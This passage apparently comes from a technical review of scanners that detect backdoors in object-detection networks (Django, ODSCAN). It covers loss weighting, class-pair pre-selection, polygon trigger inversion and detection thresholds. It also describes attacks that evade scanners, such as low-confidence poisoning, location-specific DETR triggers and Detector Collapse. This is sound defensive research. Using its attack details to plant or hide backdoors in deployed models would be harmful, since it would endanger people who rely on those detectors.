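The effect on the patch also depends on how strongly each pixel influences each box, but the possible reductions in loss are very unequal. Raising the 74 unaffected boxes from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the total loss by 74 × 2.3 = 170, while completing the attack by raising the 10 affected boxes from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers it by only 22. Shen and colleagues conclude that the unaffected boxes determine the direction of the search and cause it to fail.

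In the evasion example, the main problem is that the gradient becomes too small. With the weak patch, the 85 background boxes contribute 0.01 each and the 15 responsive boxes contribute 0.4 each. The responsive boxes supply most of the total, but the average over all 100 boxes is only about 0.07. The penalty on patch size does not shrink in the same way, so it can outweigh the remaining gradient. At the near miss, the average is 0.02, and slightly more than half of it comes from the 99 boxes that are already background.

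### Django's Gaussian Focus Loss

Django keeps the sum over boxes but gives each box its own weight. Detector designers already had a weighted loss for a related problem. Focal loss helps a detector in training to concentrate on the boxes it still gets wrong:

focal loss = −0.25 · (1 − q)² · ln q.

A box at 0.9 has a weight of 0.0025 and a box near 0 has a weight of 0.25, a hundred times as much. This makes sense in training, because the network should eventually get every box right. A trigger search needs roughly the opposite weighting, because the boxes that stay near 0 are mostly those that the attacker never poisoned.

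Shen and colleagues wanted a weight that is small for boxes that do not respond, large for boxes that are beginning to respond, and small again for boxes that have already changed. A bell curve has this shape. Their Gaussian Focus Loss for box k is

−IoU(bₖ, bᵥ) · φ(qₖ^γ; μ, σ) · ln qₖ, with φ(z; μ, σ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²).

The IoU factor gives more weight to boxes that fit the victim closely. Probabilities near μ, the centre of the curve, receive the most weight, and σ sets how far that weight spreads. The search starts with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2 and adjusts both along with the patch. The table compares the weights for a perfectly overlapping box, with γ = 1 for the Gaussian curves. The last column shows a hypothetical later stage of the search.

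| Target-class probability | Focal loss | Gaussian, start (μ = 0.1, σ = 2) | Gaussian, later (μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.198 | 3.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.184 | below 0.000001 |

At the start, the curve is so wide that all boxes have nearly the same weight, and the loss is close to a plain average apart from the IoU factor. Shen and colleagues report that σ then falls and μ rises, so the weight concentrates on boxes with higher target-class probabilities. If 10 boxes have a target-class probability of 0.3 and 74 have one of 10⁻¹⁰, the 10 boxes contribute 9% of the gradient under the plain average and 89% under the later weights in the table.

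The formula alone does not explain why the curve narrows. Widening the curve from σ = 2 would reduce every weight and therefore the loss, so plain gradient descent on σ would make the curve wider.

The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. Shen and colleagues scanned 20 traffic-sign detectors using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, instead of the Gaussian. The ROC-AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the Gaussian and between 0.60 and 0.70 for the adapted versions of Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel. Shen and colleagues suspect that the Laplace distribution scored lower than the Gaussian because its sharper peak gives too few boxes a substantial weight.

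### ODSCAN's warm-up and box selection

ODSCAN handles the same problem in two stages. During the warm-up, Cheng and colleagues optimise the patch for all boxes that might be affected, which are those near the victim or, for injection, those away from existing objects. The loss is the plain sum of −ln qₖ over these boxes minus the same sum over all other boxes, so minimising it also pushes the other boxes away from the target class.

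The warm-up rarely finds a working trigger. Its purpose is to show which boxes respond at all. In the second stage, called dynamic box selection, each term is multiplied by the box's current confidence in the target class:

loss of box k = −qₖ · ln qₖ, with the first qₖ acting as a weight.

This works only if the scanner treats the weight as a constant within each step. If the gradient also passed through the weight, descent would lower the confidence of every box below about 0.37, where −q ln q peaks. With a constant weight, the gradient at the target's raw score has size q(1 − q), which is 10⁻¹⁰ for an unaffected box, 0.25 for a box at 0.5, and 0.09 for a box at 0.9. The 74 unaffected boxes now contribute less than 10⁻⁸ in total. Like Django's curve, this weighting emphasises boxes with mid-range confidence, but it has no extra parameters to tune.

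The formula also explains the warm-up. If every box starts at 10⁻¹⁰, every weight is practically zero and the patch hardly changes.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the method on an SSD with an injection backdoor. With the true trigger, a few background boxes have a high target-class probability, while most stay low. After 20 rounds of warm-up, some boxes have higher probabilities than the rest, but none has reached the confidence threshold. Ten rounds of box selection then raise the probabilities of the leading boxes above the threshold.

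Their plot also shows the loss falling slightly during the warm-up and steeply as soon as selection begins. The rise in confidence is better evidence than this steep drop. If the plotted loss includes the new weights, it would drop at that moment even if the patch stayed the same, because the weights reduce the terms of all unaffected boxes to almost zero. The demonstration was also easier than a real scan, since Cheng and colleagues gave the search the trigger's true position and shape.

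Better weights help only if the group includes the boxes the attacker targeted and the search uses the right classes. Wang and colleagues, who have their own scanner, tested ODSCAN on scene-level attacks such as Detector Collapse. ODSCAN labelled every model clean, and increasing the optimisation steps from the usual 30 to 100 made no difference.

### What the repairs add

Shen and colleagues removed the Gaussian weights from Django and scanned eight traffic-sign detectors of each design, four clean and four trojaned.

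| Detector | ROC-AUC with Gaussian Focus Loss | ROC-AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| DETR | 0.875 | 0.750 |

Scanning times stayed within 1% of the originals, so the improvement does not come from extra computation. The drop in all three designs is some evidence that the weights help. But four trojaned and four clean models form only 16 pairs, and on Faster R-CNN and DETR the difference is two pairs in the wrong order.

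Differences of this size also appear without any change to the method. Django's default setting scored 0.875 on Faster R-CNN in the ablation but 1.0 in a separate test of starting values, which also used eight models per design. That gap equals the whole effect of the Gaussian weights on this detector. Across the six pairs of starting values, scores ranged from 0.75 to 1.0, and a starting centre of 0.2 generally did worse than 0.1.

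Cheng and colleagues tested their box selection on 12 clean and 12 trojaned traffic-sign detectors. ODSCAN classified 91.7% of them correctly with selection and 83.3% without it. Both versions raised one false alarm, but ODSCAN detected 11 trojaned models with selection and 9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing ODSCAN's limits on the trigger's shape reduced detection more, to 6 of the 12 trojaned models.

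They also varied the length of the warm-up on a sample of the same size:

| Rounds of warm-up | Trojaned models detected (of 12) | False alarms (of 12) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 91.7% |
| 20 | 11 | 1 | 91.7% |
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 83.3% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop at 30 warm-up rounds to a long warm-up leaving too many boxes under consideration. The reason may be simpler. Their released code runs 30 inversion steps in total by default, so if the experiment used the same total, 30 rounds of warm-up left no steps for box selection. Consistent with this, the counts in that row exactly match those of the version without box selection.

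Neither ablation tests the simplest alternatives to averaging. For misclassification, the loss could cover only the most responsive box, and for evasion, only the box that is hardest to suppress. The adapted scanners did not use these losses either, so their poor results show that a plain average works badly on detectors, but not how well Neural Cleanse or Tabor would do with a more suitable loss.

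An attacker who knows that a scanner favours confident boxes can train the backdoor to be less confident. Shen and colleagues tried this on SSDs by setting the training label to a mixture, for instance 0.51 for the target class and 0.49 for the victim's. Django still detected the backdoor when the target class's share was 0.8 or 0.6. At 0.51, Django's score fell to 0.6, below the detection threshold of 0.8. However, the attack then worked on only 57% of images if the user ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.6.

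Cheng and colleagues ran the same attack against ODSCAN. Even at 0.51, ODSCAN recovered a patch that worked on every image. The patch's average confidence was only 0.497, compared with 0.002 on a clean model, so the search succeeded but left a weaker signal for the final decision.

### Is the loss misaligned on DETR too?

DETR has 100 candidate boxes, and its training assigns only one of them to each object. It could therefore escape the problem, because few boxes compete for the same object, or suffer from it, because all but one of them learn to predict background. Published measurements do not settle the question:

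| Detector | Loss during a plain search | Response of each box to the true trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | plotted for one injection model | plotted for three models |
| Faster R-CNN | plotted for one evasion model | no plot |
| DETR | no plot | no plot |

Wang and colleagues included DETR in their additional tests, but their method does not measure how individual boxes respond to a trigger.

The closest evidence comes from clean models. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, examined four later variants of DETR on COCO photographs. They found that several queries often place an accurate box on the same object, but only one assigns it a realistic confidence, while the others assign it almost no confidence. Faster R-CNN and the single-stage detector YOLOv3 showed similar trends.

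They derive this behaviour from DETR's training loss. Let P be the probability that training will match a given query to the object. The loss is lowest if the query gives all object classes together a probability of

P ÷ (P + 0.1 · (1 − P)),

where 0.1 is the reduced weight that DETR's training gives to background. A query with P = 0.95 should report an object with a probability of 99%, and one with P = 0.001 should report it with a probability of 1%. The low-confidence queries still learn to draw accurate boxes because training may occasionally match one of them to the object and would then penalise a bad box.

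If trojaned DETRs behave the same way, averaging the loss over boxes would mislead the search on them too, though less severely. With six queries on one object, a trigger that lifts the main query to 0.9 for the target class and leaves the other five at 0.001 gives a mean loss of 5.8, although the attack succeeds. Before an evasion trigger works, the main query might give background a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.999. The mean loss is then 0.38, even though the model still detects the object. That is misleadingly low, but more than ten times the 0.03 of the near miss among 100 boxes.

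Django's ablation is consistent with this, since removing the Gaussian weights also lowered the score on DETR. But two pairs out of 16 is weak evidence, and a lower score doesn't show how individual queries respond. Park and colleagues worked only with clean models, and a backdoor could change which query reports the object. TrojAI's round 13 includes trojaned DETRs, so a simple, direct test would be to stamp the true triggers on clean images and record the target-class probability of each query near the victim, as Shen and colleagues did for SSD.

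## How do scanners cut down the classes, positions and boxes they must try?

Even with a good loss, a scanner still has to choose the victim and target classes, where to put the patch, and which box should change. COCO's 80 object classes form 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs of victim and target. Evasion and injection add another 160 pairs, because the background can also be the target or the victim.

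Cheng and colleagues report that the adapted versions of Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel took about 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI's round 10 allowed 10 minutes. On COCO, the only dataset in round 10, the three scanners took 103 to 186 hours, more than 600 times the limit. The average is lower because it includes detectors with far fewer classes.

### From two billion boxes to a few

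In an image of 300 by 300 pixels, the left and right sides of a box can fall on any two of 301 vertical lines, which gives 301 × 300 ÷ 2 = 45,150 choices. The top and bottom have the same number of choices, so the image contains 45,150² possible boxes, or about 2 billion. An exhaustive scanner would have to try every combination of a box for the trigger and a box where the target should appear. That makes about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations for every class pair, not counting the search over the trigger's pixel values.

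ODSCAN avoids trying almost all of the classes, positions and boxes. It first moves the search to before the confidence filter and NMS. These filters either keep a box or delete it, so a patch that raises a box's confidence from 0.01 to 0.04 leaves the final output unchanged, and gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The class probabilities of the candidate boxes change smoothly with the pixels, so ODSCAN optimises those and uses the filtered output only to check whether a finished patch works.

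When a localization backdoor appears to move a box, it makes two changes of class, one to background and one from it. ODSCAN searches for these changes with its ordinary classification loss, so it needs no position term or search over coordinates, even though the defender does not know where the box will go. Either change alone would be enough to expose the model.

The scanner also does not need to consider all 2 billion places where a target box could appear, because the detector can only report boxes from the candidates it produces. To check how well these candidates cover an image, Cheng and colleagues ran a clean SSD on one picture, drew 100 random boxes, and found the best-matching candidate for each. Most matches had an IoU above 0.5, so SSD's 8,732 candidates stand in fairly well for the 2 billion. They tested only one model and one image, and did not repeat the check on DETR, which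 has only 100 candidates. ODSCAN narrows the candidates further during the search by favouring boxes that begin to respond.

ODSCAN limits the trigger positions to try by stamping its patches only on or around the victim, on the assumption that a trigger far from its victim rarely works. For an SSD trained on COCO, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Exhaustive search | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|
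| Victim and target class | 6,480 pairs, including the background | 5 pairs |
| Place of the trigger | about 2 billion boxes | on or near the victim |
| Place of the target box | about 2 billion boxes | 8,732 candidates, narrowed during the search |

### Guessing the class pair from clean images

Once a scanner has limited the boxes it must try, the number of class pairs determines how long the scan takes. On SSD, Neural Cleanse averages roughly 26 seconds per pair on DOTA, a set of aerial photographs with 18 classes, 30 seconds on traffic signs and 68 seconds on COCO. At that rate, COCO's 6,320 pairs take about five days.

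Both purpose-built scanners shorten the list by exploiting a side effect of poisoning that Shen and colleagues call backdoor leakage. During training, the model learns that a victim with a small patch belongs to the target class. It then tends to give that class a higher probability even on victims without the patch.

Django looks for leakage in clean images. It runs the model on the images of one class, lists the five most probable classes for each box, and counts how often each class appears in these lists. If another class appears in at least half of the lists, Django keeps the two classes as a pair. Suppose the clean images of stop signs produce 800 boxes, and "yield" is among the five most probable classes in 480 of them. Its frequency is 0.6, so Django searches for a patch that turns stop signs into yield signs. The table gives the average number of pairs per model.

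| Dataset | All ordered pairs | Pairs that Django keeps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2,602 | 46.9 | 98.2% |
| DOTA | 306 | 51.0 | 83.3% |
| COCO | 6,320 | 92.9 | 98.5% |

The true pair survived in more than 88% of the trojaned models on every dataset. In the rest, Django never tries the pair the attacker chose, but it can still succeed if another pair happens to activate the backdoor.

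ODSCAN strengthens the leakage by stamping randomly generated patches on or near the objects of each class. Some of these patches resemble the real trigger enough to have part of its effect. ODSCAN then collects the candidate boxes that overlap an object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and averages their probabilities for every other class. It ranks all class pairs by this average and keeps the top five. In one TrojAI model whose backdoor turns horses into bears, "bear" ranked second, after "horse" itself.

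A clean model also has pairs at the top of its list, since some classes simply look alike. Pre-selection therefore cannot tell a trojaned model from a clean one, and it can fail if natural lookalikes push the true pair off the list. Cheng and colleagues measured how often the true pair made the list, using 12 trojaned traffic-sign detectors for each effect:

| Pairs kept | Misclassification | Evasion | Injection |
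|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 5 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Five pairs are enough here, and doubling the number does not help detect the injection model that the scan missed. Injection leaves a different trace because the model learns the trigger itself as an object. It is not trained to associate ordinary background with the target class, so the target stands out only if a random patch resembles the trigger. Cheng and colleagues describe one injection model that ODSCAN missed for this reason. Raising the number of random patches from 30 to 500 per class produced a close enough match to reveal the target class, but slowed the scan.

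ODSCAN's rate of 35 out of 36 with five pairs is higher than Django's 88% with dozens, but the scanners were tested on different selections of models. ODSCAN's figures also include injection, which Django's main tests leave out. Cheng and colleagues checked coverage only on traffic signs, and not for localization.

### Why Faster R-CNN needs more pairs

Shen and colleagues varied the two settings of Django's pre-selection (list length and required frequency) and recorded how many pairs each detector design needed to reach high coverage. SSD and DETR needed fewer than 100, while Faster R-CNN needed about 200.

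They suggest, as "one potential reason", that the backdoor signal is less prominent in Faster R-CNN because it is trained in two stages, while SSD and DETR are trained in one. They did not test this. The number of classes probably doesn't explain the gap, because COCO has the most pairs to choose from and all of their COCO models were SSDs. Cheng and colleagues do not report coverage for each detector, so it is unclear whether random patches would close the gap.

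A longer list of candidates takes more time to scan. Django took an average of 2,129 seconds on Faster R-CNNs trained on traffic signs, compared with 861 on SSDs and 229 on DETRs. TrojAI's round 13 allowed 1,800 seconds, so Django would have been too slow for Faster R-CNN there. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the competition might require more aggressive pre-selection.

### How much time pre-selection saves

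Cheng and colleagues compared scanning times in hours. The number of classes, which was 32 for the traffic signs, determines the number of pairs in the second column.

| Dataset and detector | Ordered pairs | Neural Cleanse | Tabor | Pixel | ABS | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, SSD | 992 | 8.21 | 9.68 | 7.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 992 | 40.59 | 34.52 | 32.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
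| Traffic signs, DETR | 992 | 3.89 | 7.68 | 3.97 | not run | 0.05 |
| COCO, SSD | 6,320 | 119.67 | 131.51 | 102.91 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 6,320 | 166.67 | 171.67 | 185.92 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| DOTA, SSD | 306 | 2.21 | 2.72 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| DOTA, Faster R-CNN | 306 | 12.70 | 11.92 | 12.73 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The ODSCAN paper describes its scanner as about 500 times faster than the first three scanners, but the factor depends heavily on the number of classes. Against Neural Cleanse, it ranges from 37 for SSD on DOTA to about 1,700 for SSD on COCO. Cutting DOTA's 306 class pairs to five should by itself make a scan about 61 times faster, and cutting COCO's 6,320 to five about 1,260 times. These estimates are close enough to the measured factors to suggest that pre-selection accounts for most of the speedup. ABS is about as fast as ODSCAN because it also narrows the search, using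 suspicious neurons.

ODSCAN was slowest on Faster R-CNN, even though it tries five pairs on every detector. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Faster R-CNN's larger number of parameters. That may contribute to the gap with SSD, which has 35 million parameters against Faster R-CNN's 44 million. But the standard version of DETR has 41 million, so parameter count hardly explains why scanning DETR took less than a quarter of the time.

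Removing pre-selection raised ODSCAN's average time on 24 traffic-sign detectors from 449 to 8,565 seconds. In this small sample, ODSCAN detected 11 of the 12 trojaned models with or without pre-selection, and removing it increased false alarms from one to two.

Django's ablation is less informative, despite its more dramatic results, because the low scores mostly reflect unfinished scans. Without pre-selection, its ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.625 on SSD, from 0.875 to 0.5 on Faster R-CNN, and from 0.875 to 0.625 on DETR. Shen and colleagues stopped every scan after an hour and based the verdict on whatever the scanner had found by then. Django's usual pace on SSD is very roughly 18 seconds per pair, so an hour covers about 200 of the 2,602 pairs in an average traffic-sign model.

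The same cut-off affected the adapted scanners, so Shen and colleagues also gave them Django's pre-selection. Most of their scans then finished in well under an hour, which made them competitive with Django in speed. On SSDs trained on DOTA, all three were slightly faster. But their ROC-AUC stayed below Django's in every combination of dataset and detector, so a short list of pairs does not make up for a misaligned loss.

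A shorter list can also reduce false alarms, because every extra search on a clean model is another chance to find a patch that works by accident. If each search had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, a scan of 6,320 pairs would raise a false alarm on 99.8% of clean models, a scan of 93 pairs on 9%, and a scan of five pairs on 0.5%. The real benefit must be smaller, because pre-selection favours pairs of classes that the model already confuses, and accidental patches are easiest to find for those pairs.

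### Does a trigger act only near its victim?

Cheng and colleagues illustrate their assumption about position with a misclassification model from TrojAI's round 13, in which the trigger changes a traffic sign's label only when it is close to the sign. They report the same pattern in many TrojAI models but don't give a count. They expect this pattern because, they argue, a trigger that works from a distance in many different scenes requires such strong poisoning that simple checks like ODSCAN's pre-selection would expose it.

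Global triggers, which affect every object of the victim class in an image, are an exception, but they need not be a problem for the scanner. ODSCAN can handle triggers that work at a distance as long as they also work up close, and Cheng and colleagues observed this in the TrojAI models with distant triggers.

BadDet's global misclassification attack is a harder test, because its trigger sits in the corner of the image and turns every object into the target class. Cheng and colleagues trained 10 clean and 10 trojaned traffic-sign detectors of each of three designs:

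| Detector | Attack success rate | Trojaned models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 87.6% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| YOLOv3 | 84.2% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

They explain the result by treating the attack as ordinary misclassification applied to more objects. This accounts for the class pair, since any victim class works, but not for the position. A patch beside an object would have to activate a backdoor learned from a trigger in the corner. This is plausible because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in an image. ODSCAN also detected 39 of 40 models in which the trigger was the presence of a second ordinary object, such as a traffic light, which can be some distance from the victim.

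The BadDet test covers three convolutional designs but not DETR. The best evidence on trigger position in DETR comes from Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*. They reasoned that DETR's self-attention, which connects all parts of the image, might change how far a trigger's effect reaches. They said they would compare DETR with convolutional detectors, but their position results cover only DETR. They trained DETRs on images with a trigger in the top-left corner, then moved the trigger across the image in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over all positions. They tested their own attack the same way; it is meant to work with the trigger anywhere in the image.

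| Effect on DETR | Trigger learned in one corner: ASR in that corner | ASR averaged over all positions | Attack meant to work anywhere: ASR in the corner | ASR averaged over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object takes the target class | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Objects of one class disappear | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| False objects of one class appear | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

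Cheng and colleagues use "local" to describe the distance between the trigger and the victim, while Liu and colleagues use it for the distance between the trigger and the place where the model learned it. In DETR, a trigger in the corner affects objects all over the image but stops working if someone moves it. In a smaller DETR, a 50-pixel trigger worked about 83% of the time within a few dozen pixels of its original place and about 6% of the time on average over the whole image.

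Such a backdoor breaks the assumption that distant triggers also work up close. ODSCAN would place its patches next to the objects, where even the attacker's exact trigger would usually fail. It is unknown whether ODSCAN would miss these models, because Liu and colleagues did not test any scanner, and Cheng and colleagues did not try the global attack on DETR. The gap between the 4.5% on DETR and ODSCAN's success on convolutional detectors could also come from the training data, which was everyday photographs for one set of models and traffic signs for the other. A scanner could cover this case by also trying fixed positions, but a 12 by 12 grid would turn five searches into 720.

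The attack that works anywhere in the image should be easier for ODSCAN to detect, because its trigger also works beside the victim object. The attack reduced DETR's accuracy on clean images only slightly, with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 falling from 72.2 to 70.2 for the version that relabels every object. Cheng and colleagues predicted that pre-selection would reveal such strong poisoning, but this remains untested.

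ODSCAN can also miss a trigger whose effect is too local. Cheng and colleagues describe a localization model whose trigger has to cover the entire sign. ODSCAN missed this model because a patch covering only part of the sign worked on 50% of images, below the required 60%. They object that such poisoning is not legitimate, since the trigger hides the victim's features. An attacker has no reason to avoid it on those grounds, although people would notice a sign hidden behind a sticker more easily. Their account of this model, number 51 in round 13, is also inconsistent, because elsewhere they use it as an example of injection, and their results by attack type list all 15 localization models as detected.

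A scanner does not have to find a trigger's exact position, because the trigger's effect spreads to its surroundings. *DETOUR* found this spread in DETR, and *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes it in Faster R-CNN, where a trigger affects many of the anchors around it.

### Attacks without a class pair

Pre-selection assumes that the backdoor turns one particular class into another. A trigger with several effects can still meet this assumption. Cheng and colleagues trained 30 SSDs whose triggers combined two or three effects, such as making one object appear and another disappear. ODSCAN, which needs to find only one of the class pairs, detected all 30.

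Untargeted attacks have no single target class, but many still contain pairs of source and target classes. In *DETOUR*, for example, untargeted misclassification shifts every label to the next class on the list, so each class has a fixed target. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scene-wide attack with two versions. Sponge floods the output with false detections, and Blinding makes the detector treat everything as background.

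| Attack | What the detector does | Pair for a scanner to find |
|---|---|---|
| BadDet global misclassification | gives every object one target class | any other class and the target class |
| Untargeted misclassification | shifts every label to the next class | one for each class |
| Untargeted disappearance | reports no objects | any class and the background |
| Untargeted generation | reports false objects with random labels | background and no fixed class |
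| Detector Collapse, Blinding | misses most objects | any class and the background |
| Detector Collapse, Sponge | reports a flood of false objects | background and no fixed class |

Random labels are the main difficulty. If a trigger creates one false object per image and all 80 classes are equally likely, a patch aimed at one class will succeed on about 1 image in 80, far below ODSCAN's threshold of 60%. A trigger that creates many false objects may be easier to detect, because with 200 per image, a given class would appear at least once in 92% of images.

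On COCO, Detector Collapse reduced the mAP of backdoored Faster R-CNN models from about 36 on clean images to 0.4 under Sponge and 6.6 under Blinding when the trigger was at a random position in each image. Sponge also raised the time per image from 77 to 754 milliseconds on one graphics card, because NMS had many more boxes to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 and found that neither fine-tuning nor pruning removed it, but they did not run a scanner.

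Blinding does offer class pairs, but it could still be hard for ODSCAN to detect, partly because of the trigger's size. The default trigger in *Detector Collapse* is 12.5% as wide as the image, while ODSCAN searches inside a square about 6% as wide. Enlarging the square doesn't solve this. When Cheng and colleagues doubled its width to 12%, ODSCAN detected only 5 of 12 trojaned traffic-sign models, down from 11.

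ODSCAN's loss may be another obstacle, because it penalizes changes to boxes away from the victim, and a trigger that disrupts the whole scene causes many such changes. This penalty alone is not enough to prevent detection, since ODSCAN detects BadDet's global attack, which also changes objects throughout the image. Running ODSCAN on Blinding alone, with the background fixed as the target class and a larger search square, would help show how much these obstacles matter.

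## How can a scanner tell a planted trigger from a natural weakness?

Suppose a scanner has tried the right pair of classes and found a patch that works on 60% of the defender's clean images. The detector may contain a backdoor whose trigger the patch only roughly resembles, or it may be a clean detector that easily confuses the two classes. In the second case, the patch is a natural adversarial patch, which fools a model that has no planted backdoor. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, recovered patches worked on only 50 to 70% of images for many trojaned detectors and on 60 to 70% for some clean ones.

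A scanner can recover planted triggers more accurately, so that the recovered triggers work more often than natural patches, or it can look for another difference between the two; ODSCAN does both.

### Why a near copy of the trigger can fail

On image classifiers, a rough copy of the trigger is often enough, as the undersized patches from Neural Cleanse showed. Cheng and colleagues describe a detector on which a rough copy failed, model 77 from TrojAI's round 13. Its trigger is a small grey triangle, which the detector reports as an object of the target class. They gave Neural Cleanse the trigger's true position, size and target class, which no defender would know. The resulting patch still did not look like the triangle and had a very low attack success rate (ASR). ODSCAN recovered a close copy of the triangle, which worked on every validation image.

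They attribute the failure to trigger specificity, meaning that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. An attacker can make a trigger specific by also training the model on correctly labelled images that contain near misses. In round 13, NIST made some triggers work only if the polygon had the right colour, texture or shape, or was on the right part of the object. For example, a red square might activate the backdoor while a red triangle did not. NIST also added spurious triggers, which break one of these conditions and leave the correct label unchanged. A network trained on both kinds of image has to learn to tell them apart.

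Specificity also makes the search harder. Gradient descent improves a patch in small steps, so it needs a partly correct patch to have a partial effect. A backdoor that does not respond to near copies of its trigger provides little signal for those steps. But the grey triangle case does not prove that specificity was the only problem, because the loss Neural Cleanse uses also works badly on injection backdoors.

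### Restricting the search to polygons

ODSCAN addresses this with polygon region inversion, which optimises the outline of the patch along with its colours. The patch lies inside a small square, usually 5 to 10% as wide as the image. Four straight lines can each cut off one corner, leaving a polygon with at most eight sides. Each line crosses two sides of the square and needs one number for each crossing, so eight numbers define the whole outline. This suits TrojAI well, since Shen and colleagues report that its triggers have three to eight sides.

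A pixel belongs to the patch if it lies on the inner side of all four lines. Scale the square so that its sides have length 1, and take the line from (a, 0) to (0, b), which cuts off the corner at (0, 0). For a pixel at (x, y), compute

v = b·x + a·y − a·b.

This value is positive on the inner side of the line and negative in the corner. (The explanation in the ODSCAN paper keeps the opposite side, but its combined formula for the four lines keeps the middle of the square.) A simple mask would be 1 where v is positive and 0 elsewhere. A tiny shift of the line would then usually change no pixel at all, and gradient descent would have nothing to follow. ODSCAN therefore replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth step,

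H(v) = ½ · tanh(γ · v) + ½,

where γ sets how steep the step is. Let a and b both be 0.5 and γ be 10. A pixel at (0.4, 0.3) has v = 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.1, which gives H = 0.88. A pixel at (0.2, 0.1) has v = −0.1 and H = 0.12. Moving the line slightly changes both values, so the search can adjust a and b.

The shape mask is the product of the four step values at each pixel. ODSCAN multiplies it by the ordinary Neural Cleanse mask, optimising both together, so the final patch can be more complex than a polygon.

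Restricting the trigger's shape mattered most for accuracy among the four components that Cheng and colleagues removed in turn. When the search could use any shape within the square, ODSCAN missed five more trojaned models, and its accuracy on 24 traffic-sign detectors fell from 91.7% to 70.8%. The sample is small, but this loss is harder to attribute to chance than the loss of two models when dynamic box selection was removed.

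The recovered triggers are also accurate enough to repair a model. Cheng and colleagues stamped them on clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned SSD and Faster R-CNN models on these images. The attack success rate fell to almost zero for misclassification, injection and localization backdoors. Fine-tuning on clean images without the triggers removed only the localization backdoor.

The polygon restriction makes ODSCAN miss triggers that are far from a polygon. Cheng and colleagues trained an SSD with a trigger made of random specks across the whole image, which had an ASR of 99.4%. ODSCAN picked the right pair of classes but recovered a patch that worked on only 10% of images. Without the restriction, it recovered one that worked on all of them. Cheng and colleagues consider such triggers unlikely in practice. A defender who disagrees could run the search with and without the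 restriction, but this would take more time and create more chances of a false alarm.

### How large should the patch be?

The width of the square matters about as much as the shape. Cheng and colleagues tried four widths on 12 trojaned and 12 clean traffic-sign detectors:

| Width of the square, as a share of image width | Trojaned models detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 83.3% |
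| 6% | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 91.7% |
| 12% | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 66.7% |
| 25% | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 62.5% |

They attribute the misses at larger widths to the trigger's specificity. Planted triggers are usually 5 to 10% as wide as the image, so a search that starts from a much larger patch may never find the exact trigger.

Shen and colleagues also found that Django did worse with larger patches, but they attribute the drop to the opposite kind of error, false alarms on clean models. As the starting region grew from 30 by 30 pixels to 50 by 50, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.75 on SSD and from 0.875 to 0.75 on Faster R-CNN and DETR. Both kinds of error are plausible, since a larger patch has more room to fool a clean model and is also harder to shape into one particular trigger. ODSCAN may avoid the extra false alarms because it rejects patches with low confidence.

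The best patch width also differs between the scanners. Django works best at 30 pixels, about 12% of the width of a 256-pixel image, but ODSCAN missed more than half of the trojaned models at that width. A defender therefore cannot reuse one scanner's patch size in the other, even for the same triggers.

### Clean models that a patch can fool

Model 18 from round 13 shows the opposite problem. Cheng and colleagues searched for a patch that would turn one traffic sign into another and found one that worked on 60% of images. It also looked like the triggers that TrojAI planted. They attribute its success to the similarity between the two signs and to the patch covering part of what distinguishes them.

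Success rates alone separate the two kinds of model only partly. On TrojAI's training models, ODSCAN's recovered patches had an average ASR of 0.85 if the model was trojaned and 0.42 if it was clean. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold between these averages, at 0.6, but some clean models still exceeded it. They therefore added a second condition. ODSCAN reports a model as trojaned only if a recovered patch has

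ASR ≥ 0.6 and confidence in the target class ≥ 0.8.

ODSCAN also checks confidence because training should make a trojaned model highly confident in the target class when the trigger is present, while a natural patch should only push a clean model across the boundary between two classes. In an ablation on 24 detectors, the attack success rate (ASR) condition alone caught all 12 trojaned models but raised four false alarms. With the confidence condition added, ODSCAN caught 11 and raised one false alarm.

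The evidence for the exact threshold of 0.8 is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared five triggers recovered from trojaned models with five natural patches from clean ones. The average confidence was above 0.95 for the triggers and 0.8 for the natural patches. At least one natural patch must therefore have scored 0.8 or higher, so it would have met the confidence condition and only the ASR condition could have rejected it.

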